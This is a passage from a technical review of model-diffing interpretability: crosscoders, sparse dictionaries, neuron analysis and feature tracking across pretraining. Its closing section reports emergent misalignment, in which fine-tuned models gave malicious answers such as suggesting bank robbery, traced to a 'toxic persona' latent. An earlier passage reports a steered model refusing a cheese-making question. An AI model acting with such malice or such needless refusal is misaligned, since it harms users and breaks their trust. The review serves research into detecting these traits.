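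If only the chat model uses a concept, the base decoder has no reason to include it, and d_j^base should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore classify latents by their relative decoder norm:

Δ_norm = ½ · ((‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖) + 1)

The scale runs from 0, for a latent that only the base model uses, to 1, for one that only the chat model uses. Equal norms give 0.5. With a base norm of 0.2 and a chat norm of 1.0, the result is ½ · (0.8 / 1.0 + 1) = 0.9.

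Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if it scores from 0.9 to 1.0, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and base-only from 0 to 0.1. The latent in the example is at the edge of the chat-only range, even though its base direction is still a fifth as long as its chat direction. Many latents fall between these ranges and belong to no group.

### Why shared concepts can look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can produce a chat-only latent for a concept that the base model also represents.

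They call the first complete shrinkage. It happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. In a simplified loss with one dimension, let a be the concept's strength in a model's activation and d the strength that the decoder gives it:

½(a − d)² + 0.4 · d

The best d is a − 0.4, or zero if that would be negative. If a is 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, d is 0.6 for the chat decoder and 0 for the base decoder. The relative norm is then 1, the same as for an entirely new concept, even though the base model represents this one at almost a third of the chat model's strength. The missing 0.3 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

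The second, latent decoupling, can happen even if the concept is equally strong in both models. A latent with a strength of 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty, leaving out μ, of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The crosscoder could instead learn two latents with the same direction, one for each model. Their penalties are 3 × (1 + 0) and 3 × (0 + 1), which also add up to 6. The reconstruction is the same too, so training doesn't favor the single shared latent.

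An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end wouldn't have this problem. Its penalty would use the length of the joined direction, √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, so the penalty would be 4.2 for the shared latent and 6 for the pair. Adding the two norms separately makes it easier for one of them to reach zero, which was meant to help the crosscoder find differences between models, but it also removes the lower penalty for sharing a latent.

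Training favors decoupling more when the two models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of texts. An accurate dictionary would then need three latents, one for the texts where both models use the concept and one for each model's additional texts. The crosscoder can reach the same loss with two latents, one per model, each covering all the texts where that model uses the concept.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different texts. Some pairs were almost never active together, which suggests that both models represent the concept in the same way but use it in different situations. If so, fine-tuning changed when the concept is used but did not add a new one.

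### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a chat-only latent was present in the base model after all. Their method, latent scaling, takes the latent's chat direction and finds the multiple β that best fits a target y:

β = Σ f_j · (d_j^chat · y) / (Σ f_j² · ‖d_j^chat‖²)

with both sums running over a large sample of tokens. They calculated β for each model and divided the base value by the chat value.

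For complete shrinkage, the target is the part of the activation that the other latents do not explain. In the example above, that part is 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. The latent's strength is 1 and its chat direction has length 0.6, so β is 0.5 for the base model and 1.67 for the chat model. The ratio of the base β to the chat β is 0.3, which matches the concept's true relative strength even though the base decoder was zero.

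This ratio misses decoupling, because the twin latent already accounts for the concept in the base model and leaves no error. The second ratio therefore uses the reconstruction as the target. If a twin contributes the concept to the base reconstruction, the two β values are similar and the ratio is close to 1. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most of the chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder did not meet both criteria.

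They also trained a crosscoder without the L1 penalty. It uses BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of inputs, on average 100 per input, and sets the rest to zero. A latent's rank depends on

f_j · (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

Once a latent is among those kept, an accurate base direction adds no penalty, so the concept with a base strength of 0.3 can keep that direction. Its relative norm would be ½ · (0.7 + 1) = 0.85, outside the chat-only band. Splitting a shared concept into twin latents now has a disadvantage too, because the pair takes two of the available places instead of one.

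The change had a large effect on the counts. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents and kept about 100 active at a time:

| Group | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

The share of apparently new concepts fell from 4.3% to 0.2% of the dictionary, even though the models and data were the same. The number of chat-only latents is therefore a poor measure of how much fine-tuning added, at least until someone has checked the latents individually.

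When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, to match the size of the L1 group, more of them passed the scaling tests than in the L1 group at every threshold. The smaller number therefore doesn't mean that the BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer differences. Its relative norms also correlated well with the two ratios, at 0.87 for the error and 0.73 for the reconstruction, so the relative norm is a reasonable measure in this crosscoder, although it is misleading in the L1 version.

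BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a chat-specific latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model. To remove this bias, the researchers tried selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise.

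The L1 problem also appeared in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and in a smaller crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same Gemma models. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the L1 penalty causes the problem. It is still unclear how well BatchTopK works on much larger models.

### Do the new latents produce chat behaviour?

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have little influence on its answers. Minder and colleagues therefore took the base model's activation, added a chosen set of latents in their chat directions, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

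h_S = h^base + Σ_{j in S} f_j · d_j^chat

They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the unmodified chat model on 512 conversations. The two models differ most at the start of an answer, where the divergence was more than three times the average over whole answers, so the researchers also reported it separately for the nine tokens after the first.

Replacing all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the early tokens, with almost identical results for the two crosscoders. The crosscoders differed when the researchers ranked the 3,176 latents by relative norm and tested each half separately. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the early divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the bottom half. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling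 instead produced nearly the same result as the BatchTopK crosscoder.

This is good evidence that latent scaling identifies latents that matter. It is weaker evidence about what the base model lacks, because the encoder computes each f_j partly from the chat model's activation. The intervention therefore gives the hybrid model information about when each concept should be active, which the base model might not be able to compute.

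The crosscoder's dictionary also misses much of the difference. Over whole answers, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstructed part, though the reconstructed part closed far more over the early tokens. The crosscoder seems to represent fairly well how the chat model begins an answer, but much less of what it does later.

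Minder and colleagues tried a much simpler intervention, using the chat model's activation at the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's and the base model's activation everywhere else. This did as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly better. Around 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly at these markers. Perhaps chat training teaches the model to summarize the request there and select what kind of answer to give.

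The latents give more detail than the simple intervention about what that decision involves. One was active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a statement of dislike for French people, and another showed the opposite pattern. A single refusal direction, like the one Du and colleagues measured, would not separate these two triggers. Other latents responded to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. When the researchers strengthened the latent for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model declined, citing the need for "specific knowledge, equipment, and safety precautions".

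Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from one the base model already had that has started to appear in new situations. Testing the base model on a wider range of prompts could settle some cases, because if any prompt activates the concept, fine-tuning didn't create it.

Boughorbel and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to compare the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a variant trained further with SimPO, a form of preference training that needs no reference model. The latents that distinguished the SimPO variant more often concerned safety, other languages and following instructions, and less often concerned the model itself or the handling of hallucinations. This suggests changes that a benchmark average could hide. However, the categories depend on how the researchers labelled the latents, and a category with many latents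 may not have a large effect on answers. Steering with a few latents from each category would be a useful check.

Researchers have also trained crosscoders on successive pretraining checkpoints, and used SAE latents to trace unwanted "personas" to fine-tuning.

### Modelling only the difference

A crosscoder devotes most of its latents to concepts that both models share. An alternative is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation on the same token and train an SAE on the result:

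δ = h^chat − h^base

Concepts that did not change cancel out, so the whole dictionary is available for those that did. The following invented cases compare this with an ideal crosscoder, for a concept whose direction is the same in both models:

| Case | Strength in base | Strength in chat | Difference | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Amplified | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.8 |
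| New | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |

The amplified concept falls between the crosscoder's bands, so a researcher who inspects only the chat-only latents would miss it. The difference SAE finds it but can't distinguish it from the new concept, because both change by 3. A researcher who finds a latent in the difference still has to look for it in the base model.

A difference SAE is also sensitive to rotation. If a concept's direction changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the later layers adjust, the difference is (−1, 1), and the SAE has to represent a change that has no effect on the output. A crosscoder can represent the concept as one feature with a different direction in each of its two decoders. Difference SAEs are therefore more reliable for studying light fine-tuning than for comparing checkpoints far apart in training.

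Delta-Crosscoder (2026) combines the two approaches. It keeps the crosscoder's shared dictionary and BatchTopK but adds a loss term that favours directions in which the models differ. It is designed for narrow fine-tuning, which changes so little in the model that representing the changes barely reduces a standard crosscoder's loss.

All of these methods compare activations, and an activation can change because the layer's weights changed or because its input did. Transcoders can help separate the two. Whereas an SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output through a sparse set of latents. Hu and colleagues (2026) used this idea to model only the part of the computation that fine-tuning changed:

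MLP_tuned(x) ≈ MLP_base(x) + Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j

Both sides have the same input x, so the latents describe a change in the MLP's weights. If fine-tuning changed an earlier layer but not this MLP, the sum should be close to zero, even if the activations differ greatly. Hu and colleagues applied the method to a reasoning model and traced its tendency to write words such as "wait" to a small share of the latents. Removing those latents made answers shorter, often without reducing accuracy.

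The restriction to MLPs is also the method's main weakness. Prakash and colleagues found that arithmetic training had improved entity tracking, but the improvement came through attention heads, so a method that models only MLP changes would miss much of it.

### Are learned dictionaries worth it?

Several results in 2025 lowered expectations of SAEs. Wu and colleagues built AxBench, a test of how well methods detect and steer concepts in Gemma 2 models. Prompting was best at steering, simple difference-in-means directions did well at detection, and SAEs were not competitive at either. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on SAE latents did not consistently beat ordinary probes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results and gave SAEs a lower priority.

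These tests use concepts that the researcher can name in advance and illustrate with labelled examples. Simple methods have an advantage because they can use the labels directly. Model diffing often starts without labels, so dictionaries may still be useful for it despite these results. But the results suggest that once a crosscoder has found a candidate concept, a probe or steering vector built for that concept may be better for studying it.

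The instability between seeds is a bigger problem for diffing. If a second crosscoder would have found different chat-only latents, a researcher can't treat the first set as a list of what changed. Training two or three crosscoders and keeping the latents that recur would help, although it multiplies the compute needed. Interpretable latents and good scores also don't show that training created a concept, because SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can do well on the usual summary scores.

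Another doubt is whether concepts are directions at all. In *the world inside neural networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a model that represents a car's position in a simulation. Moving the activation in a straight line from one position to another garbled the output along parts of the path. Some paths crossed the activation for a third position, and the car jumped there. A sparse dictionary might divide such a curved representation among many latents. If fine-tuning then bent the curve slightly, the comparison could show many small changes instead of one.

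### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire questioned whether researchers needed learned dictionaries. He had co-written the 2020 work that made neurons and circuits popular objects of study. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that InceptionV1's later layers seemed incoherent because of architectural problems and weak tools, not superposition. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

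According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He calls this pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. For example, a language-model neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself".

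Cammarata's evidence on language models is preliminary. In many such models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign, or pole, separately. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also reports that he could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Because the model is the same, the gain must come from better tools, a different standard for interpreting neurons, or both.

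Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is a large part of it, because he considers the definition of a single meaning too loose. Some of the essay's examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A broad enough description fits almost any set of images or texts, so a stricter test is whether it predicts which new inputs will activate the neuron. Nanda also doubts that explaining neurons one by one can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that looks harmless might play a quite different role in combination with others.

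The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examines prediction and concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Its sparsity test kept only the most strongly activated neurons on each token. In a mixture-of-experts Qwen model, keeping only 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts raised the loss by 2.9%.

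That result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. This gives both sides some support, because larger models are proportionally sparser but a full account of any one prediction involves many more neurons.

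Other work suggests that examining a neuron's output resolves part of the dispute. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This fits Cammarata's view better than it fits arbitrary mixing, although a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

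Neurons have a practical advantage for comparing models. Neuron 2,760 in a given layer of the base model clearly corresponds to neuron 2,760 in the same layer of the fine-tuned model, and rotation is less of a worry for neurons than for the residual stream. Comparing neurons also requires no dictionary, so the results don't vary with a dictionary's random seed, and no sparsity penalty creates false differences. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that comparing each neuron with its base version helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. From their case study, Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, much as earlier studies of circuits had found.

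Readable neurons don't guarantee a short explanation. When Yang and colleagues studied how preference training reduces toxicity, they found that more than half of MLP neurons had moved in the helpful direction, each by a small amount. A complete list of these changes would be accurate but almost useless to a reader. A learned dictionary might summarise them in a few latents, if the changes line up along a few directions. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest a similar trade-off in detection, since their selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

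## Circuits and features followed through pretraining, 2024–2026

Following a mechanism through pretraining requires many checkpoints from a single run, whereas comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version requires only two sets of weights. Few developers release these intermediate checkpoints. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 came without them, so most of the evidence about pretraining comes from smaller models that research groups trained and published in full.

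### What the public checkpoints can show

EleutherAI's Pythia suite has models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Every model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000 (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*). All sizes saw the same text in the same order, which makes comparisons between them cleaner. But if something happens at the same step in every size, the text at that point could be the cause.

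Each Pythia training step processes 2.1 million tokens, so the gap between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 covers about a billion tokens, and each later gap covers about two billion. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Pythia has only one checkpoint in that window, at step 2,000. A head that formed in 50 steps could therefore look the same as one that took 900, and a mechanism that appeared and disappeared between two checkpoints would be missed.

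OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, offers more checkpoints and longer training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists about 1,454 checkpoints for the first OLMo models, and OLMo 2 was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs to Pythia, for a total of ten random seeds at each of five sizes. The runs also differ in data order, so researchers can check whether a result depends on a particular run.

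### The heads change but the algorithm persists

Tigges and colleagues tracked how Pythia models performed four simple tasks over the course of training. The models had to choose the right name after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", pick a pronoun that fits a name, choose an end year for a war that was later than its start year, and make a verb agree with its subject. The researchers measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion.

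To find a circuit, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components mattered. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from a corrupted prompt.

In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, followed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models learned the name task or just before. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while the two largest learned it at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter model.

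Individual attention heads were much less stable than performance. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which continues sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", stopped doing so near the end of training, while a head in layer 11 took over.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the final Pythia-160M model solves the name task. Induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared. A second group uses this information to steer the name-mover heads away from "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary". Other heads lower the probability of the repeated name. For each of the three steps, the researchers calculated

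share = (effect of ablating the identified heads) / (effect of ablating all heads that could play that part)

If ablating the identified heads lowers the logit difference by 1.4 and ablating all the candidates lowers it by 2.0, the identified heads' share of the effect is 70%. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They didn't shift dramatically when heads changed roles.

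The researchers identified the heads by function at each checkpoint, so the result is good evidence that the same kinds of head continued to produce most of the effect. But at a share of 50%, other heads produce half of a step's effect, and their computation may have changed. The algorithm test covered only the name task, and only checkpoints where all the head types were present. On the pronoun task, the circuit's components changed considerably even late in training. Researchers revisiting a circuit at another checkpoint should therefore search for heads by function rather than position.

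### Matching features between checkpoints

A latent in a learned dictionary has no fixed position in the model, so researchers need a way to match it from one checkpoint to the next. Xu and colleagues' SAE-Track trains a sparse autoencoder on the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one, so that a latent keeps its index while its direction adapts. In their main example, on Pythia-410M, the first autoencoder needed 300 million tokens of training and each later one needed 15 million or fewer.

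Starting each autoencoder from the previous one could by itself make a latent seem stable. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran the chain backwards from the final checkpoint, and features formed in much the same way. So the pattern doesn't depend on starting at the first checkpoint, but a backward chain also tends to preserve what it starts with.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained one crosscoder on 32 checkpoints at once. They did this for the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. As in a crosscoder for two models, the length of a latent's decoder vector for a checkpoint shows how strongly that checkpoint represents the feature. To check this interpretation, they trained probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a latent was active. The probes' error fell as the decoder length rose, with an average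 correlation of −0.87.

The crosscoder can still split one feature in two, as happened in the comparison of base and chat models. Ge and colleagues saw this rarely, among very active features. But if a concept's representation changed abruptly, the concept could appear as one latent that ends and another that begins.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used only two or three checkpoints per crosscoder, chosen where accuracy or activations changed most. They studied Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. A crosscoder for three checkpoints took roughly 12 hours on one GPU, but the result depends on which checkpoints the researcher picks.

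### One feature from random weights to the end

Xu and colleagues describe a latent for the word "firm" in Pythia-410M. Before training, it responded to both "hold firm and cherish" and "oil firm for decades". A network with random weights can have such a latent because every occurrence of "firm" has the same input embedding. Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, the examples that activated it most strongly were mostly about companies, but they still included a firm mattress. By the end of training, they were all about companies.

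Most latents for single words existed from the start, like this one. Latents for broader concepts formed later. One came to respond to both "authentication" and "getRole()", which share few letters but both concern user access. To measure how such a feature forms, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most at the final checkpoint and calculated

M(t) = (average similarity among the 25 activations at step t) − (average similarity among random activations at step t)

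Similarity is the cosine between two activations. If the two averages are 0.7 and 0.4, M is 0.3. For single words, M was usually high from the beginning, while for concepts it started low and rose gradually. Choosing the 25 examples at the final checkpoint partly ensures that they end up similar, so when and how smoothly M rises is more informative than how high it ends up. The measure would probably also miss the change in "firm", because if all 25 examples contain that word, they should be fairly similar even before the model distinguishes its meanings.

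Feature directions also changed during training. Xu and colleagues compared each latent's direction with its final one and found that the similarity rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Many latents kept turning after their meaning had settled, so a probe fitted when the "firm" latent first responded only to the company sense of the word could lose accuracy later.

Ge and colleagues found a more abrupt change in Pythia-160M. After about step 1,000, most features pointed in a direction nearly perpendicular to their earlier one, and from then on they rotated slowly. There is no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so we can't tell from the data how quickly the turn happened.

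Most features that formed during training persisted. Ge and colleagues report that these features were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a feature that forms early in training, because many of the checkpoints come at the very beginning. A feature that appeared at step 2,000 and never disappeared would be present at 20 of them, or 62.5%.

### From words to grammar

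The order from single words to broader concepts also appears in the work of Bayazit and colleagues, who measured features by their effect on subject–verb agreement. For each latent, they estimated how much removing it would shift probability from the right verb to the wrong one. They then expressed the size of that effect at each checkpoint as a share of the total over all three:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effect| over the three checkpoints)

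These are some of the latents they found in Pythia-1B. The last column is the final checkpoint.

| What the latent detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ans" as part of a word | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
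| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then hardly changed, but new grammatical latents kept appearing. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, latents shared by several languages replaced some early latents for single languages. The overlap was greatest among Latin-script languages and much smaller for Hindi and Arabic.

The shares may exaggerate how specific latents are to one checkpoint. The loss that Bayazit and colleagues describe includes the same L1 penalty that made shared concepts look new in comparisons of base and chat models. If the penalty shrinks a latent's direction to zero at one checkpoint, the latent's measured effect there is also zero, even if the model represents the concept weakly.

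Ge and colleagues also found that more complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when the features peaked, accounting for about 10% of the variation. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

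The corresponding attention heads form in the same order, but the timing differs. Step 10,000 comes after 21 billion tokens, whereas induction heads appear in Pythia after about 2 billion. Perhaps the heads first learn to copy in general, and the middle layer later develops more specialised features from their output. The rule for identifying induction features may also have missed earlier, weaker ones.

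On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns contributed to verb agreement first, and features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" contributed later. Several of these features were the largest contributor at different points in training. Removing a few dozen features disrupted performance at every stage of training, so the model relied on a small set of features whose importance changed, much like the heads in the name task.

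### The shape of the whole activation space

Dictionaries describe changes feature by feature and depend on how well researchers match the features. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, avoided matching by measuring how many dimensions a model's activations effectively use. They recorded the final-layer vector at the last token of about 10,000 texts and found the perpendicular directions along which these vectors vary most. If p_i is direction i's share of the total variance, the effective rank is

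exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 1.38, although the vectors still vary in both directions. Rotating the whole space leaves the shares unchanged, so the rotations that make old probes give wrong results don't change the effective rank.

In OLMo 2 and Pythia models, the loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but the effective rank went through three phases:

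1. In the **warmup** phase, while the learning rate was rising, the activations collapsed onto a few directions. Early checkpoints produced repetitive text that largely ignored the prompt.
2. In the **entropy-seeking** phase, the effective rank grew by a factor of two to three. The models' predictions came to resemble the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data, and this resemblance peaked late in the phase.
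3. In the **compression-seeking** phase, variance became concentrated in fewer directions again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came in this phase.

Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a small linear model. It first learned to separate common tokens, then ran out of dimensions and represented rarer ones along directions it already used. The later compression disappeared when all tokens were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions. Uneven token frequencies combined with too few dimensions are therefore a plausible cause of the compression, but the link between the phases and abilities in real models is still a correlation.

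A lower effective rank also doesn't mean that a model has lost information. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from Pythia-1B, its accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 22.5%. The effective rank depends heavily on the highest-variance directions, which contributed little to accuracy on this task.

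The crosscoder results partly agree with these phases. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia first learned mostly how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Their estimate of how many dimensions the features occupy fell and then rose around step 1,000, but they don't describe a later contraction like the third phase. The two measures can differ because theirs depends on how much the features' directions overlap, while the other depends on variance.

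### After pretraining

Li and colleagues then measured effective rank in the Tülu 3.1 models, which went through three stages of post-training from Llama 3.1 8B. The rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Because the stages ran in sequence, the fall may depend partly on the earlier stages.

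The researchers also tested the effect of reinforcement learning on competition mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts, but fewer when each had 256. This suggests that it found correct answers more reliably but explored fewer kinds of solution. This pattern would fit the lower effective rank, but the experiment doesn't show that the change in geometry caused the change in answers. Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning left the direction of activations almost unchanged, so even a consistent fall in rank could reflect a fairly small change in the model.

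### What repeats and what varies

The broad sequence seems fairly robust. Li and colleagues saw the same three geometric phases in two model families, and Xu and colleagues saw words come before concepts in three sizes of Pythia and two of Stanford's GPT-2 models. *PolyPythias* likewise found that task performance, internal representations and the development of the weights were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

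The details vary more between models. In the smaller Stanford model, nearly all activations pointed in the same direction early in training, so SAE-Track could follow features reliably only after that phase. Tuomi's five Pythia models shared distinctions, but the top tokens for them differed. A stable benchmark score across seeds therefore doesn't imply that the same heads or directions produce it.

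Dictionaries can also differ between checkpoints without a change in the model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders are unstable between training runs, and that this affects tracking. When a latent changes its meaning between checkpoints, the model may have reorganised, or the latent may have come to represent something else because of how the autoencoder was trained. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with three seeds, and all of them reconstructed the activations well, but that doesn't establish that they learned the same latents.

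A researcher can check a specific claim by going back to the activations. For example, to test whether the model learned to separate the two meanings of "firm", they could collect sentences that use the word about companies and mattresses, and train a new probe at each checkpoint to tell the meanings apart. If the probe improves as the latent narrows, the change is probably in the model. If the probe could already separate the meanings much earlier, the latent changed mainly because of how the autoencoder divided up the activations.

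## Tracing unwanted traits to fine-tuning, 2025–2026

Fine-tuning can amplify features from pretraining that developers did not intend to change. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

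According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented insecure code as educational. Exposure to insecure code therefore can't be the whole cause. The models may have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give a user such code without a warning.

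Reported rates of misaligned answers depend on the model, the data and the scoring. Usually another language model grades each answer. In the protocol that *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes, the grader scores alignment and coherence out of 100. The researchers discard answers with coherence below 50 and count each remaining answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found rates of 17% to 35% across its models and topics. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which used a different scale, found a rate above 40% in OLMo 3 7B after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The rate varied widely between questions and was generally highest on those about safety and harm.

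### The toxic persona latent

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned only on incorrect car-maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

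Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information than a written example of a bad answer. Wang and colleagues therefore take the result as a sign that the model already had a representation of broadly bad behaviour that training could easily reach.

To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pretraining data. They kept this dictionary fixed and ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions. For each latent j, they calculated

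Δ_j = (average f_j in the fine-tuned model) − (average f_j in the original model)

where f_j is the latent's activation strength. They took 1,000 latents with large increases and steered GPT-4o with each of them. From these they selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

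The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase in activation. In pretraining text, it responded mostly to speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others concerned sarcasm. The researchers argue that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Amplifying a malicious character lowers the loss by making the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviours more likely.

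A dictionary fitted before fine-tuning can describe the change only using features it already contains, so this method favours explanations based on existing features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses part of this problem. The researchers extracted persona directions before any misaligned model existed, then intervened on them and on matched random directions. They conclude that the persona directions are a cause of the misalignment and don't just describe models that are already misaligned.

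The steering step is also important, because ranking features by change in activation only produces a list of candidates. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that most of the features that had risen or fallen furthest concerned things such as prompt structure or particular tokens, and had no apparent connection to alignment. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had risen, while those for refusal and empathetic language had fallen.

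### Detection and repair

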